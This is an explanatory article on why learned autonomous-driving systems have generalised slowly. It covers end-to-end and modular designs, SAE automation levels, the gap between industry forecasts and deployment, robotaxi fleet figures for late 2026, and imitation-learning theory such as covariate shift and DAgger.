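# Why learned driving systems generalise slowly, and how supervised driver assistance differs from driving without a supervisor

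## How learned driving works and who is responsible at the wheel

Driving automation is the use of sensors and computers to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle, continuously and in traffic. Engineers once wrote the rules for this by hand, but over the past decade neural networks have taken over much of the work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which are adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples. Drivers can now buy such a system as an assistant that steers and brakes while they watch the road. In some cities, passengers can also hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the assistants as completing most trips with no correction from the driver. The driverless taxis arrived years later than most of the industry had forecast, and they still run only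 in places and conditions that their operators have chosen.

### One left turn through two designs

Engineers call a left turn across oncoming traffic "unprotected" when there is no green arrow to hold that traffic back.

In a modular system, separate pieces of software handle the turn one after another. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module locates the car on a stored map. The perception module turns the data into a list of objects, such as a car 60 metres away approaching at 15 metres per second and a pedestrian at the kerb of the side street. The prediction module predicts each object's movement over the next several seconds and calculates that the oncoming car will reach the junction in four. If the turn takes five seconds, the planning module rejects every path that starts the turn now and selects one that makes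 the car wait. The control module converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

An engineer reviewing a bad turn in such a system can inspect each of these intermediate results and find the wrong one. But each module takes the previous one's output as given, so errors carry forward. If perception had wrongly placed the oncoming car at 90 metres, the predicted arrival time would have been six seconds, and a planner working correctly would have pulled out without a sufficient gap. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists this accumulation of error across interfaces among the main limits of modular designs. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers who write the rules by hand cannot write one for every traffic situation, because the variety is effectively unbounded.

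In an end-to-end system, a single trained network takes in images and produces a planned path or a set of steering and acceleration commands. It need not contain an explicit description such as "car, 60 metres, 15 metres per second". During training, the software measures the difference between the network's output and the desired one, traces that error back through every layer, and adjusts all the layers together. The network can therefore develop whatever internal description of the scene is most useful for driving. It may learn to respond to an oncoming car that is slowing down, although no engineer defined "yielding". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave similar examples in a 2025 post covered in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His were deciding whether to steer around a puddle and judging whether an animal by the road intends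 to cross. However, end-to-end training makes the reason for a bad turn much harder to find. Elluswamy acknowledged this and described tools that Tesla had built to make its network easier to interpret.

Real systems fall along a range between these two descriptions. A modular system can use a neural network in every module, so it can be thoroughly learned without being end-to-end. Xu and colleagues describe how end-to-end systems, in turn, became more modular. The early research systems ALVINN and DAVE-2 were single networks that output control commands directly, and they coped poorly with rare situations and new settings. Later designs such as UniAD kept recognisable perception, prediction and planning stages but trained them jointly towards one objective, which Xu and colleagues call "modular end-to-end". GM's *Compound AI* (2026) similarly lists modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning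 and "a structured middle path".

### Two stages of training, two kinds of test

Developers commonly train an end-to-end driver in two stages. The first is imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In a simple version, training looks for the weights that minimise the average of ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖² over all the recordings, where *s* is a recorded situation, *a* is the human's action in it and π(*s*) is the network's output.

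That quantity contains no term for crashes, so an error of half a metre towards an empty verge counts as much as one towards a lorry. The method still works well in ordinary traffic, because people mostly drive competently there and recordings are plentiful. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit it with the natural lane position and smooth merging that make these cars comfortable to ride in. It works less well in the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter, because the recordings contain few examples of each. The system's own small errors can also carry it into positions that no human recording covers, a problem known as covariate shift.

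The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the expected total. For the left turn, the simulator can run the manoeuvre thousands of times against oncoming cars that speed up, brake or swerve, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for needless waiting. If developers set these penalties carelessly, the car may never turn, or it may push into traffic. Nebot and Berrio Perez list the main difficulties as reward design, the realism of the simulation and the amount of computing required. They argue that this stage can take a system past human performance because it optimises safety directly instead of resemblance to human drivers. The argument is reasonable, but it is based on the goal of the training,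 and the network can learn only from what the simulator's builders managed to reproduce.

In an open-loop test, the system plans a path from a recording of human driving, and the test measures how far that path is from the one the human took. The test is cheap and repeatable, but the system never drives. If the human waited two seconds before turning and the system would have gone at once, the test records a difference of a few metres, but not whether the oncoming car would have hit it. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next.

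Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls simulations that replay recorded traffic "open-loop" and compares them to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but don't react to the tested car. Xu and colleagues report that offline test scores often don't match performance in actual driving, and that researchers are therefore moving to closed-loop benchmarks such as CARLA and nuPlan. Developers have also put much effort into the simulators. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that can start from a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a road, and continue it with artificial camera and lidar data.

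### Who steers, who watches and who handles the fallback

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for describing who is responsible while the car is moving. It sorts driving features into six levels, and three questions are enough to tell them apart. One concerns the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

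| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who handles the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and system, one task each | Human | Human |
| 2: supervised driver assistance | System | Human | Human |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4: unsupervised driving | System, in a limited domain | System | System |
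| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

Automatic emergency braking is not in the table because it acts only for a moment in a dangerous situation and leaves the rest of the driving to the human.

The technically equivalent joint edition from ISO and SAE International (2021), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, illustrates the upper levels with examples. In one, a Level 3 feature driving in a motorway traffic jam meets a crash scene it cannot handle. It asks the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the human then steers around the wreckage. In another, a Level 4 car in a city centre has an equipment failure, so it switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The standard calls this stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition". A Level 3 system that can reach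 such a state only in some circumstances, such as where the road has a clear shoulder, is still Level 3. The standard also treats driving and fallback as separate functions, so a system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback.

The level of automation applies to the feature in use and records the roles its designers assigned to the driver and the system. A person using an assistance feature is still the driver, even if they ignore the road. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting an application for European approval, Tesla argues that the Level 2 classification of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system describes a division of responsibility and does not limit technical capability. That is a fair reading of the standard, but it also means that strong performance at Level 2 does not prove the car could drive without a driver.

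A Level 2 car, which needs a human supervisor, and a Level 4 car, which doesn't, can seem identical to a passenger. Suppose each misjudges the gap at the same left turn once in 10,000 attempts. On the other 9,999, both wait for the oncoming car and then turn smoothly. When the error comes, the Level 2 design relies on a person to notice it and brake, while the Level 4 car has only its other systems to catch it. The transport engineer Steven Shladover wrote about five years ago in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that a system with no human to rescue it therefore needs a much higher level of safety assurance than a supervised one. Waymo goes further and calls the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system into a driverless one "a false summit", though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it competes with companies that have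 taken that route.

A feature's operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standard) is the set of conditions it is designed for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for motorway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A supervised system can have a very wide domain because the human handles whatever the software does badly. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* promises driving "almost anywhere" under supervision, on any type of road, but also states that the feature does not make the car autonomous. The operator of a driverless service has to be confident about every road and kind of weather in the service's domain, and so starts with few of them.

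An intervention, or disengagement, occurs when a human takes control from the system. A Tesla driver can do this by pressing the brake or turning the wheel, among other ways. Some interventions prevent a crash, while others happen because the driver is nervous or wants a different lane. Drivers also don't intervene when they fail to notice an error. The number of interventions therefore depends on the driver as well as the software.

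Driverless cars can get remote assistance, which is advice or commands from a person at a distance, typically in the operator's control centre. Shladover lists the usual reasons for it: finding a way around an obstacle, reading a police officer's gestures, identifying an object in the road, or deciding whether an odd situation justifies breaking a traffic rule. Some developers were also considering having the remote person drive the car for part of a trip. A car that gets such help does not drop to Level 2 as long as it can bring itself to a safe stop without it.

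### What the main developers describe

Tesla comes closest to a fully end-to-end system. Elluswamy describes one continuously trained network in which the training signal runs "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", and the cars use eight cameras and no lidar. Wayve, a British company, also presents its system as end-to-end. A press release quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) describes a "safety-by-design architecture", and Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone could not be trusted to remove the network's errors. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) instead favours separate models for sensing, planning and acting, several independent kinds of sensor, and fixed safety rules that the system does not have to learn. Nebot and Berrio Perez class NVIDIA, which supplies other companies and works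 with Mercedes-Benz, among the providers of end-to-end technology. They describe its 2026 platform as a generative world model, a large dataset and an open-source driving agent. Waymo places itself between the two approaches. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers train the central model end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

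Waymo runs the best-documented driverless service, and it says the service does not rely on a pure end-to-end system. It also uses a checking layer, which the company calls "non-negotiable" for Level 4. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still produce false outputs, and that a car on the road cannot reload and try again. These are Waymo's own claims, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. Still, they mean that Waymo's mileage is weak evidence about what a single unchecked network could do.

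That mileage passed 200 million by August 2026, all of it in chosen areas. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a 2025 slide deck by the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke, listed San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta as cities in service, with Miami and Washington next. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and said early in 2026 that cars there were running without one. Basenor's *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy* (2026) reported in September that the network was growing beyond Austin, but it is a vendor's blog post and weak evidence. Wayve and Uber planned to open their first service in London during 2026, according to a February announcement carried by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of Wayve's investors. Chinese companies run driverless taxis in several cities in China.

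## Forecasts of driverless cars compared with what arrived

Shladover recalled in Scientific American that around 2016 virtually every major carmaker and technology company was predicting widespread driverless cars by 2020. The table below compares nine forecasts, some of them cautious, with what existed by the dates they gave. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021) lists the forecasts by Ford and by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving* (Brown, 2018) reports three more: Elon Musk's promise of a coast-to-coast drive, Waymo's plan for Arizona and an estimate by the chip designer Arm. *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the plans of Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks. In November 2017, General Motors gave investors a date for its subsidiary Cruise, and at a Tesla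 investor event in April 2019, Musk forecast a million robotaxis.

| Made | By | Forecast | Due | What existed then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Brin, Google | Self-driving cars are five years away | 2017 | Waymo, Google's former car project, was testing a few cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel. It had no public service. |
| 2016 | Ford | Self-driving cars are five years away | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022. |
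| 2016 | Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself across the United States | End of 2017 | No such drive had taken place. |
| 2017 | General Motors | Cruise robotaxis in dense cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers. Public driverless rides began in 2022, and GM gave up the business in 2024. |
| 2018 | Waymo | A taxi service in Arizona | End of 2018 | The service opened that December with safety drivers. The public could ride without them from October 2020. |
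| 2018 | Arm | Driverless cars for consumers, perhaps as late as 2027 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2019 | Musk, Tesla | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| About 2021 | Aurora | Driverless trucks, then taxis | 2023 and 2024 | Neither. Aurora's driverless trucks started work in 2025. |
| About 2021 | Shladover | Limited robotaxi services possible this decade, but national scale unlikely soon | 2030 | Not yet due. Waymo was in 14 US cities by September 2026. |

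Forecasts that a driverless car would exist somewhere missed by a few years. Brin was about three years early if a service in the suburbs of Phoenix counts. Forecasts of how widely driverless cars would be used missed by far more. Musk kept renewing his forecast, and Communications of the ACM lists similar predictions from 2017, 2019 and 2020, and then one for the end of 2021. In 2018 he conceded that a general solution that works well everywhere was "extremely difficult".

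The cautious forecasters did better, though not in every detail. Shladover expected freight to come first, because motorways are simpler than dense city streets, but driverless taxis in cities have grown faster than driverless trucks. Arm's date looked pessimistic in 2018 and may turn out nearly right. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, and aims to deliver the first in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

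### Fleets and rides in late 2026

Waymo reached 14 cities when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company doesn't publish a breakdown of its fleet by city. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and the minimum figures for all the cities add up to about 3,600 (relayed by Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Ride counts are more reliable in California, where operators must report them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250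 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Tesla had 42 cars on the Texas register of automated vehicles in late May 2026 and 1,507 on 17 November, against 1,321 for Waymo. The register covers cars a company is permitted to run, whether or not they carry passengers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Bloomberg's September estimates imply that only about 500 Waymo cars were working in Texas. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reports that city officials in Austin counted roughly 50 Teslas and more than 250 Waymos in June, and mentions waits of over 30 minutes for a Tesla.

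Distance driven is a better guide to experience. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September, when Waymo had more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By mid-November, Tesla was offering rides around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, while its San Francisco service remained supervised, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Amazon's Zoox, a smaller service, opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to selected users in San Francisco two months later.

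The Chinese operators report their own figures. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had over 2,300 a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East, and its cars in China averaged 21 trips a day, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had a presence in 30 cities, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). The 30 cities appear to include places such as London, where it was still testing.

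The counts for Waymo, Tesla in Texas, Pony.ai and WeRide add up to roughly 10,000 cars. Musk had forecast a hundred times as many for Tesla alone, six years earlier.

### Law and money

Law was probably not the main cause of the delay, although Communications of the ACM suggested that ethical and liability questions were perhaps the greatest hurdles to commercial use. If it had been, states with light rules should have had driverless services much earlier. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed cars to operate with no human driver, but Tesla didn't open its Austin service until 2025, and then with a monitor on board. Arizona was also permissive, but Waymo didn't offer the public driverless rides there until 2020. Hawke, E and colleagues at Wayve wrote in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) that regulators worldwide were willing to support the technology and that the underlying problem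 was technical. They were also promoting a new technical approach, but the dates in Texas and Arizona support their view.

Law affects where services open. Tesla keeps a human monitor in its San Francisco cars under California's permit rules. Waymo received California's approval for San Diego in mid-August 2026 and opened to the public there within about three weeks, so the approval was probably the last thing it was waiting for.

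Lack of money is also a poor explanation for the first missed dates. Cruise had billions of dollars from General Motors, Honda and SoftBank, and Ford and Volkswagen funded Argo AI. Waymo made agreements in 2018 to buy up to 82,000 vehicles, far more than it was ready to use. It had about 2,000 in service in August 2025.

Money has had more effect on which companies survived and how fast they could expand. Shaoshan Liu, co-founder of the robotics company PerceptIn, told Brown in 2018 that an autonomous car cost between $500,000 and $1 million to build. Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, wrote to his staff in 2022 that the company's first aim was to stay alive, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). Pony.ai relied on trucking and licensing for most of its income, and robotaxis fell from 13.1% of revenue in 2022 to 9.7% in 2024. It has since cut the cost of its driving equipment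 by 70%. Its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn enough to cover their own costs, but not the company's research and expansion. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai made an operating loss of 391 million yuan (excluding items such as share-based pay) on revenue of 299 million.

Waymo's California figures also help explain why a working service can be expensive. Its cars drove 47.9% of their miles there without a passenger in the third quarter, and remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides.

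### Hand-written rules and the limits of data

Jain and colleagues, who worked in Lyft's self-driving division, blamed the industry's engineering methods. In the usual design of 2021, which they call "Autonomy 1.0", neural networks handled perception and increasingly prediction, but people still wrote the planner. Experts defined a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path. In simplified form it is

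*C*(path) = *w*₁*c*₁(path) + *w*₂*c*₂(path) + …

Each *c* measures something undesirable, such as hard acceleration or closeness to another car, and each weight *w* sets how much that measure counts. The car follows the path with the lowest total. When a safety driver had to take over because of a planning error, engineers added a term or changed a weight. A larger penalty for passing close to cyclists might fix one failure but leave the car stuck behind a parked van somewhere else. Jain and colleagues estimated that moving to a new city could take person-years of re-tuning.

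Testing each change was also slow. The simulators relied on hand-written behaviour and were not realistic enough, so developers tested on the road and waited days or weeks for a result. Replayed recordings offered little help because the other traffic in them doesn't react. If the test car drove more slowly than the original, the recorded vehicle behind would run into it. Hand-written planners also needed very accurate perception, which required expensive sensors. The cost limited the number of test cars, so developers found fewer rare events.

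The proposed remedy, "Autonomy 2.0", was to train the planner and the simulator on recordings of human driving. Because most driving is uneventful, Jain and colleagues thought this would probably take hundreds of millions of miles of recordings, collected with cheap sensors. They left open how much data would be enough and how to check the simulator. A later paper with the same main title, *Autonomy 2.0* (2023), supports the diagnosis by noting that the number of autonomous vehicles operating in California rose only from 400 in 2018 to 1,500 in 2022. This is weak support, because the number nearly quadrupled and any of the other causes could explain the slow growth.

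Waymo's history fits part of the argument. Its first driverless service used a system that still relied heavily on engineers' expert knowledge, so hand-engineering did not make driverless operation impossible, though it may well have slowed expansion. Waymo took about five years to expand from one city to five, then reached 14 in little more than a year, after its engineers had shifted more of the driving to trained networks. But by then it also had more evidence of safety and more money, and it is impossible to tell from the dates how much each of these contributed.

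Tesla's history suggests that large amounts of cheap driving data were not sufficient for driverless service, at least with the methods Tesla had. Its customers had driven hundreds of millions of miles with its assistance software by 2023, and it switched to an end-to-end network in early 2024, but it didn't carry passengers without a monitor until 2026. Waymo had done so more than five years earlier with a much smaller fleet. Gustav Markkula, who models road behaviour at the University of Leeds, gave one possible reason in Communications of the ACM: the algorithms lacked the implicit understanding of other people that human drivers use to negotiate traffic.

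### The burden of proof and the "march of nines"

Shladover considered safety assurance the main technical challenge, and noted that developers and regulators had not agreed on "how safe is safe enough". Jain and colleagues add that the rarer the events that matter, the more road testing is needed. If this burden of proof caused much of the delay, we would expect a long interval between an impressive demonstration and a public service, and there was one. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team from 2017 to 2022, recalls a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, six years before the public could ride without a safety driver in Phoenix.

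Developers partly decide for themselves how much proof of safety they need before launch, since American regulators generally set no numerical safety target that a car must meet. Tesla removed its safety monitors after far fewer driverless miles than Waymo had accumulated. Waymo remains cautious about some of the roads and conditions its cars drive in, and in 2026 it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months. A developer that misjudges the risk can lose its business, as Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

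Karpathy gave his own explanation for the delay in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it a "march of nines": going from 90% reliability to 99% takes a certain amount of work, and each further nine takes the same amount again. If *p* is the share of trips that fail, *W* the total work and *k* the work per nine, then

*p* = 10^(−*W*/*k*)

Raising reliability from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures in every 1,000 trips. Raising it from 99.99% to 99.999% takes as much work and removes fewer than one in every 10,000. A passenger would notice the first improvement within days and might never notice the second, but a company running millions of trips needs both. On this account, someone who took a perfect ride in 2014 had seen only 90% or 99% reliability, and could easily have thought the work was almost finished.

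His evidence is mostly personal experience. He said that Tesla had gone through "maybe three nines or two nines" during his five years there, and that he didn't know the exact number. That would be 20 to 30 months for each nine, and four more at the same pace would take roughly seven to ten years. He gave no failure rates and didn't specify whether he was counting trips, miles or something else. Equal periods also don't represent equal amounts of work, because Tesla's staff and computing power changed over those years. The late arrival of driverless services fits his claim, but it would fit equally well if each nine were harder than the one before. A developer would have to release several years of failure rates, together with the effort spent on reducing them, to show which is true.

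## Theory: how small driving errors grow

Karpathy's march of nines concerns how much work it takes to make failures rarer. Another part of the delay arises because a network that copies human drivers almost perfectly from moment to moment can still drive badly over a whole trip. In the theory of imitation learning, much of the reason is covariate shift, which Xu and colleagues count among imitation learning's structural limits.

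### A drift of 20 cm

For example, a network might steer a car along a straight road at 15 metres per second, making ten decisions a second. The network learned from recordings in which people stayed close to the lane centre. A small steering error leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right. The car then drifts sideways at about 13 cm a second, and after a second and a half it is 20 cm from the centre.

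A human driver would usually have straightened up by then, so the recordings contain few images from this position and angle, and the network's output is less reliable. It may be close to "straight ahead", which was the right answer for most training images. The car drifts on to 40 cm, where the view resembles the recordings even less. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, its wheels reach the line about six and a half seconds after the original error.

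Snow or an unfamiliar city would also be a distribution shift, but in this example the road is ordinary and the car's own actions produced the unfamiliar view. Training keeps the network's average error low in the situations that human drivers reached, but how well it drives depends on its average error in the situations it reaches itself. An open-loop test also uses human recordings, so it can miss this difference entirely.

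### From one mistake to a ruined trip

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell calculated how much harm covariate shift can do. The argument below reproduces their result, as restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

Divide a trip into *T* steps and count each one as good or bad. Let *e*ₜ be the chance that the network makes a mistake at step *t* in a situation that a human driver reached, and let *e* be the average of these chances over the trip. Until its first mistake, the network has acted just as the human would, so the car is still in familiar situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most *e*ₜ. In the worst case the car never recovers, and all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from then on are bad. This gives

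expected bad steps ≤ Σ *e*ₜ(*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* Σ *e*ₜ = *T*²*e*

A minute of driving at ten decisions a second is 600 steps. If *e* is 0.0001, the bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36 bad steps, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving.

That number is a worst case. Only about 6% of minutes would contain any mistake, and 36 is 6% of 600, so reaching the bound would require every mistake to come at the very start and ruin everything after it. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the figure halves to 18. A car that has drifted 20 cm can also usually recover. But Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the figure does grow with the square of *T*, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

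A supervisor can hide how badly a network would drive alone. Suppose the driver of a Level 2 car always notices trouble and returns the car to normal driving within five seconds, or 50 steps. Each mistake can then spoil at most 50 steps instead of 600, so the worst case falls from 36 to about 3, even though the network is the same.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A human drives first, and the network trains on the recordings. The network then drives while the human states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The network trains again on the earlier recordings and these answers combined, and the cycle repeats. In the lane example, the data now include the view from 20 cm right of the centre, together with the instruction to steer left.

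For a network that has an error rate of *e* in the situations it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

expected extra cost ≤ *uTe*

where *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the only cost is the mismatch itself, *u* is 1 and the minute of driving has an expected 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 bad steps, or one in about 17 minutes. If each mistake takes two seconds to put right, *u* is 20 and the figure is 1.2. A mistake that leads straight to a crash can make *u* as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to 36.

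The comparison of 36 with 0.06 makes DAgger look better than it is. Its full guarantee adds a constant, which doesn't grow with the length of the trip but could easily exceed 0.06. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, and a strongly convex measure of error, which large neural networks generally lack. The error rate is also harder to keep at 0.0001, because it now covers the awkward situations as well as the ordinary ones.

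Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover. (NVIDIA's closed-loop driving tests in 2025 also reached a plateau.) With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. These are simple games with small linear controllers, but they isolate the problem well, since additional data helped only when it came from the learner's own mistakes.

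### Two later results that seem to conflict

The *T*² bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how much error should remain after training on a given number of trips. In the version of cloning that they studied, the network assigns a probability *p* to the action the human took, and training minimises the sum of log(1/*p*) over all the recorded steps. This is called logarithmic loss. For a human who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

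expected loss compared with the human ≤ 8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of different drivers that training could have produced, and *R* is the largest possible loss on one trip. The length of the trip appears only through *R*.

In the newer argument, the possible loss grows more slowly with trip length because the argument counts whole trips instead of steps. Suppose a candidate network would depart from the human's behaviour somewhere on 1% of trips. Several hundred recordings would almost certainly include at least one trip where the human drove differently from the network, so training would have ruled it out, however long each trip was. If trips double in length, the older argument doubles both the chance of a mistake and the damage it can do, so the loss can quadruple. In the newer argument, the chance of a departure needn't rise, so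 the loss at most doubles.

The guarantee weakens if no available network can reproduce the human exactly, because the remaining error can again build up with the length of the trip. It also weakens if the human's choices vary at random, because the loss then falls more slowly as recordings accumulate. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, methods such as DAgger cannot do better in general, but the researchers still expect corrections to help in practice. For instance, people's choice of when to change lanes may be very hard to copy, while straightening the car afterwards is easy to learn.

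Steering creates a more basic difficulty because it is continuous. If the human turned the wheel by 2 degrees, the network might output 2.01 but will almost never output exactly 2. If any difference counts as a departure, the network departs from the human on every trip, and a bound based on departures becomes useless. The analysis instead needs to consider whether the 0.01-degree error grows.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it can grow exponentially, even in a stable system. Stability here means that disturbances die away: two copies of the system that start apart and receive the same commands quickly come together. They construct a family of such systems in which a network can copy the expert's recorded actions with an average error of order ε, but any network of a simple kind will, in at least one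 of the systems, incur a cost of order

1.05^*T* × ε

when it acts for *T* steps, up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error of 1 cm would become 1.3 metres in 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The 1.05 belongs to their construction and is not a measurement of any car. For some systems that are unstable without the expert, they prove growth of order 2^*T*, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can prevent it.

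The proof uses two systems that behave identically wherever the expert goes and differ only in how they respond in a direction in which the expert never strays. A correction that steadies one system makes errors grow in the other, and the recordings are the same for both, so the network can't be trained to tell which one it is controlling. In simulations of this construction, the network's error in use rose during training while its open-loop error, measured on held-out recordings, fell. Random commands did better than all the trained networks, because the system settled down when left alone.

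The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, and a car meets only some of each set.

| Assumption | Used by | Does it fit a car? |
|---|---|---|
| One network makes every decision on the trip | Foster and colleagues | Yes |
| Training could produce a network that drives exactly like the human | Foster and colleagues | Doubtful. The recordings come from many people, who react to things the sensors miss. |
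| The human always acts the same way in the same situation | Foster and colleagues, for the bound above | No |
| The network can match an action exactly | Foster and colleagues | Not for steering or speed, but possibly for choices such as whether to overtake |
| The recordings don't show how the system responds away from the usual path | Simchowitz and colleagues | Partly. Engineers know how a car responds to steering, but not how other drivers will respond to the car. |
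| The network is smooth and has no memory | Simchowitz and colleagues, for stable systems | Often not. Many networks use several past images and plan seconds ahead. |

Foster and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't cover steering, but errors seem unlikely to grow exponentially in ordinary lane keeping. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning avoids exponential growth when the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and people do wander within their lanes. Exponential growth is more plausible where there is little human data, such as at the edge of a wet road or in a closing gap between lorries. Foster and colleagues also found no growth in error with trip length when they trained a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous, though their network had the same design as the expert it was copying.

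A small driving experiment also suggests that errors need not grow uncontrollably. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a network on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving and reports that it then drove for hours without a collision. At 20 decisions a second, an hour is 72,000 steps, far too many for the *T*² bound to be informative. But this was Kieto's observation, not the result of a controlled test. The car was alone on the road, and the simulator gave it exact points along the lane centre. The training runs also began up to 25 cm off line and 3 degrees off course, so the data included some recoveries from the kind of drift described above.

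### Teaching a network to recover

NVIDIA already addressed covariate shift in its 2016 car, PilotNet. According to Kieto, it supplemented the real camera images with views that software had shifted and rotated. A shifted image shows the road as it would look from, for example, half a metre to the right, and the training data pairs it with steering that leads back to the lane. These examples are easy to produce because nobody has to drive badly to collect them. But they cover only errors of position and angle. They don't show how a cyclist would react to a car that had drifted towards them, and they don't address causal confusion, in which a network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action.

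ChauffeurNet, a research system from Waymo, applied the same idea to the car's path. Developers displace the car from its recorded trajectory and train the network to return to it. This can produce recoveries from many positions, including ones that would be dangerous to create on a road. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) points out that some of the displaced positions may be physically impossible to reach, because a real car cannot move half a metre sideways without also changing its angle and speed. Training may then include situations that never occur, and developers still have to guess which errors the network will make.

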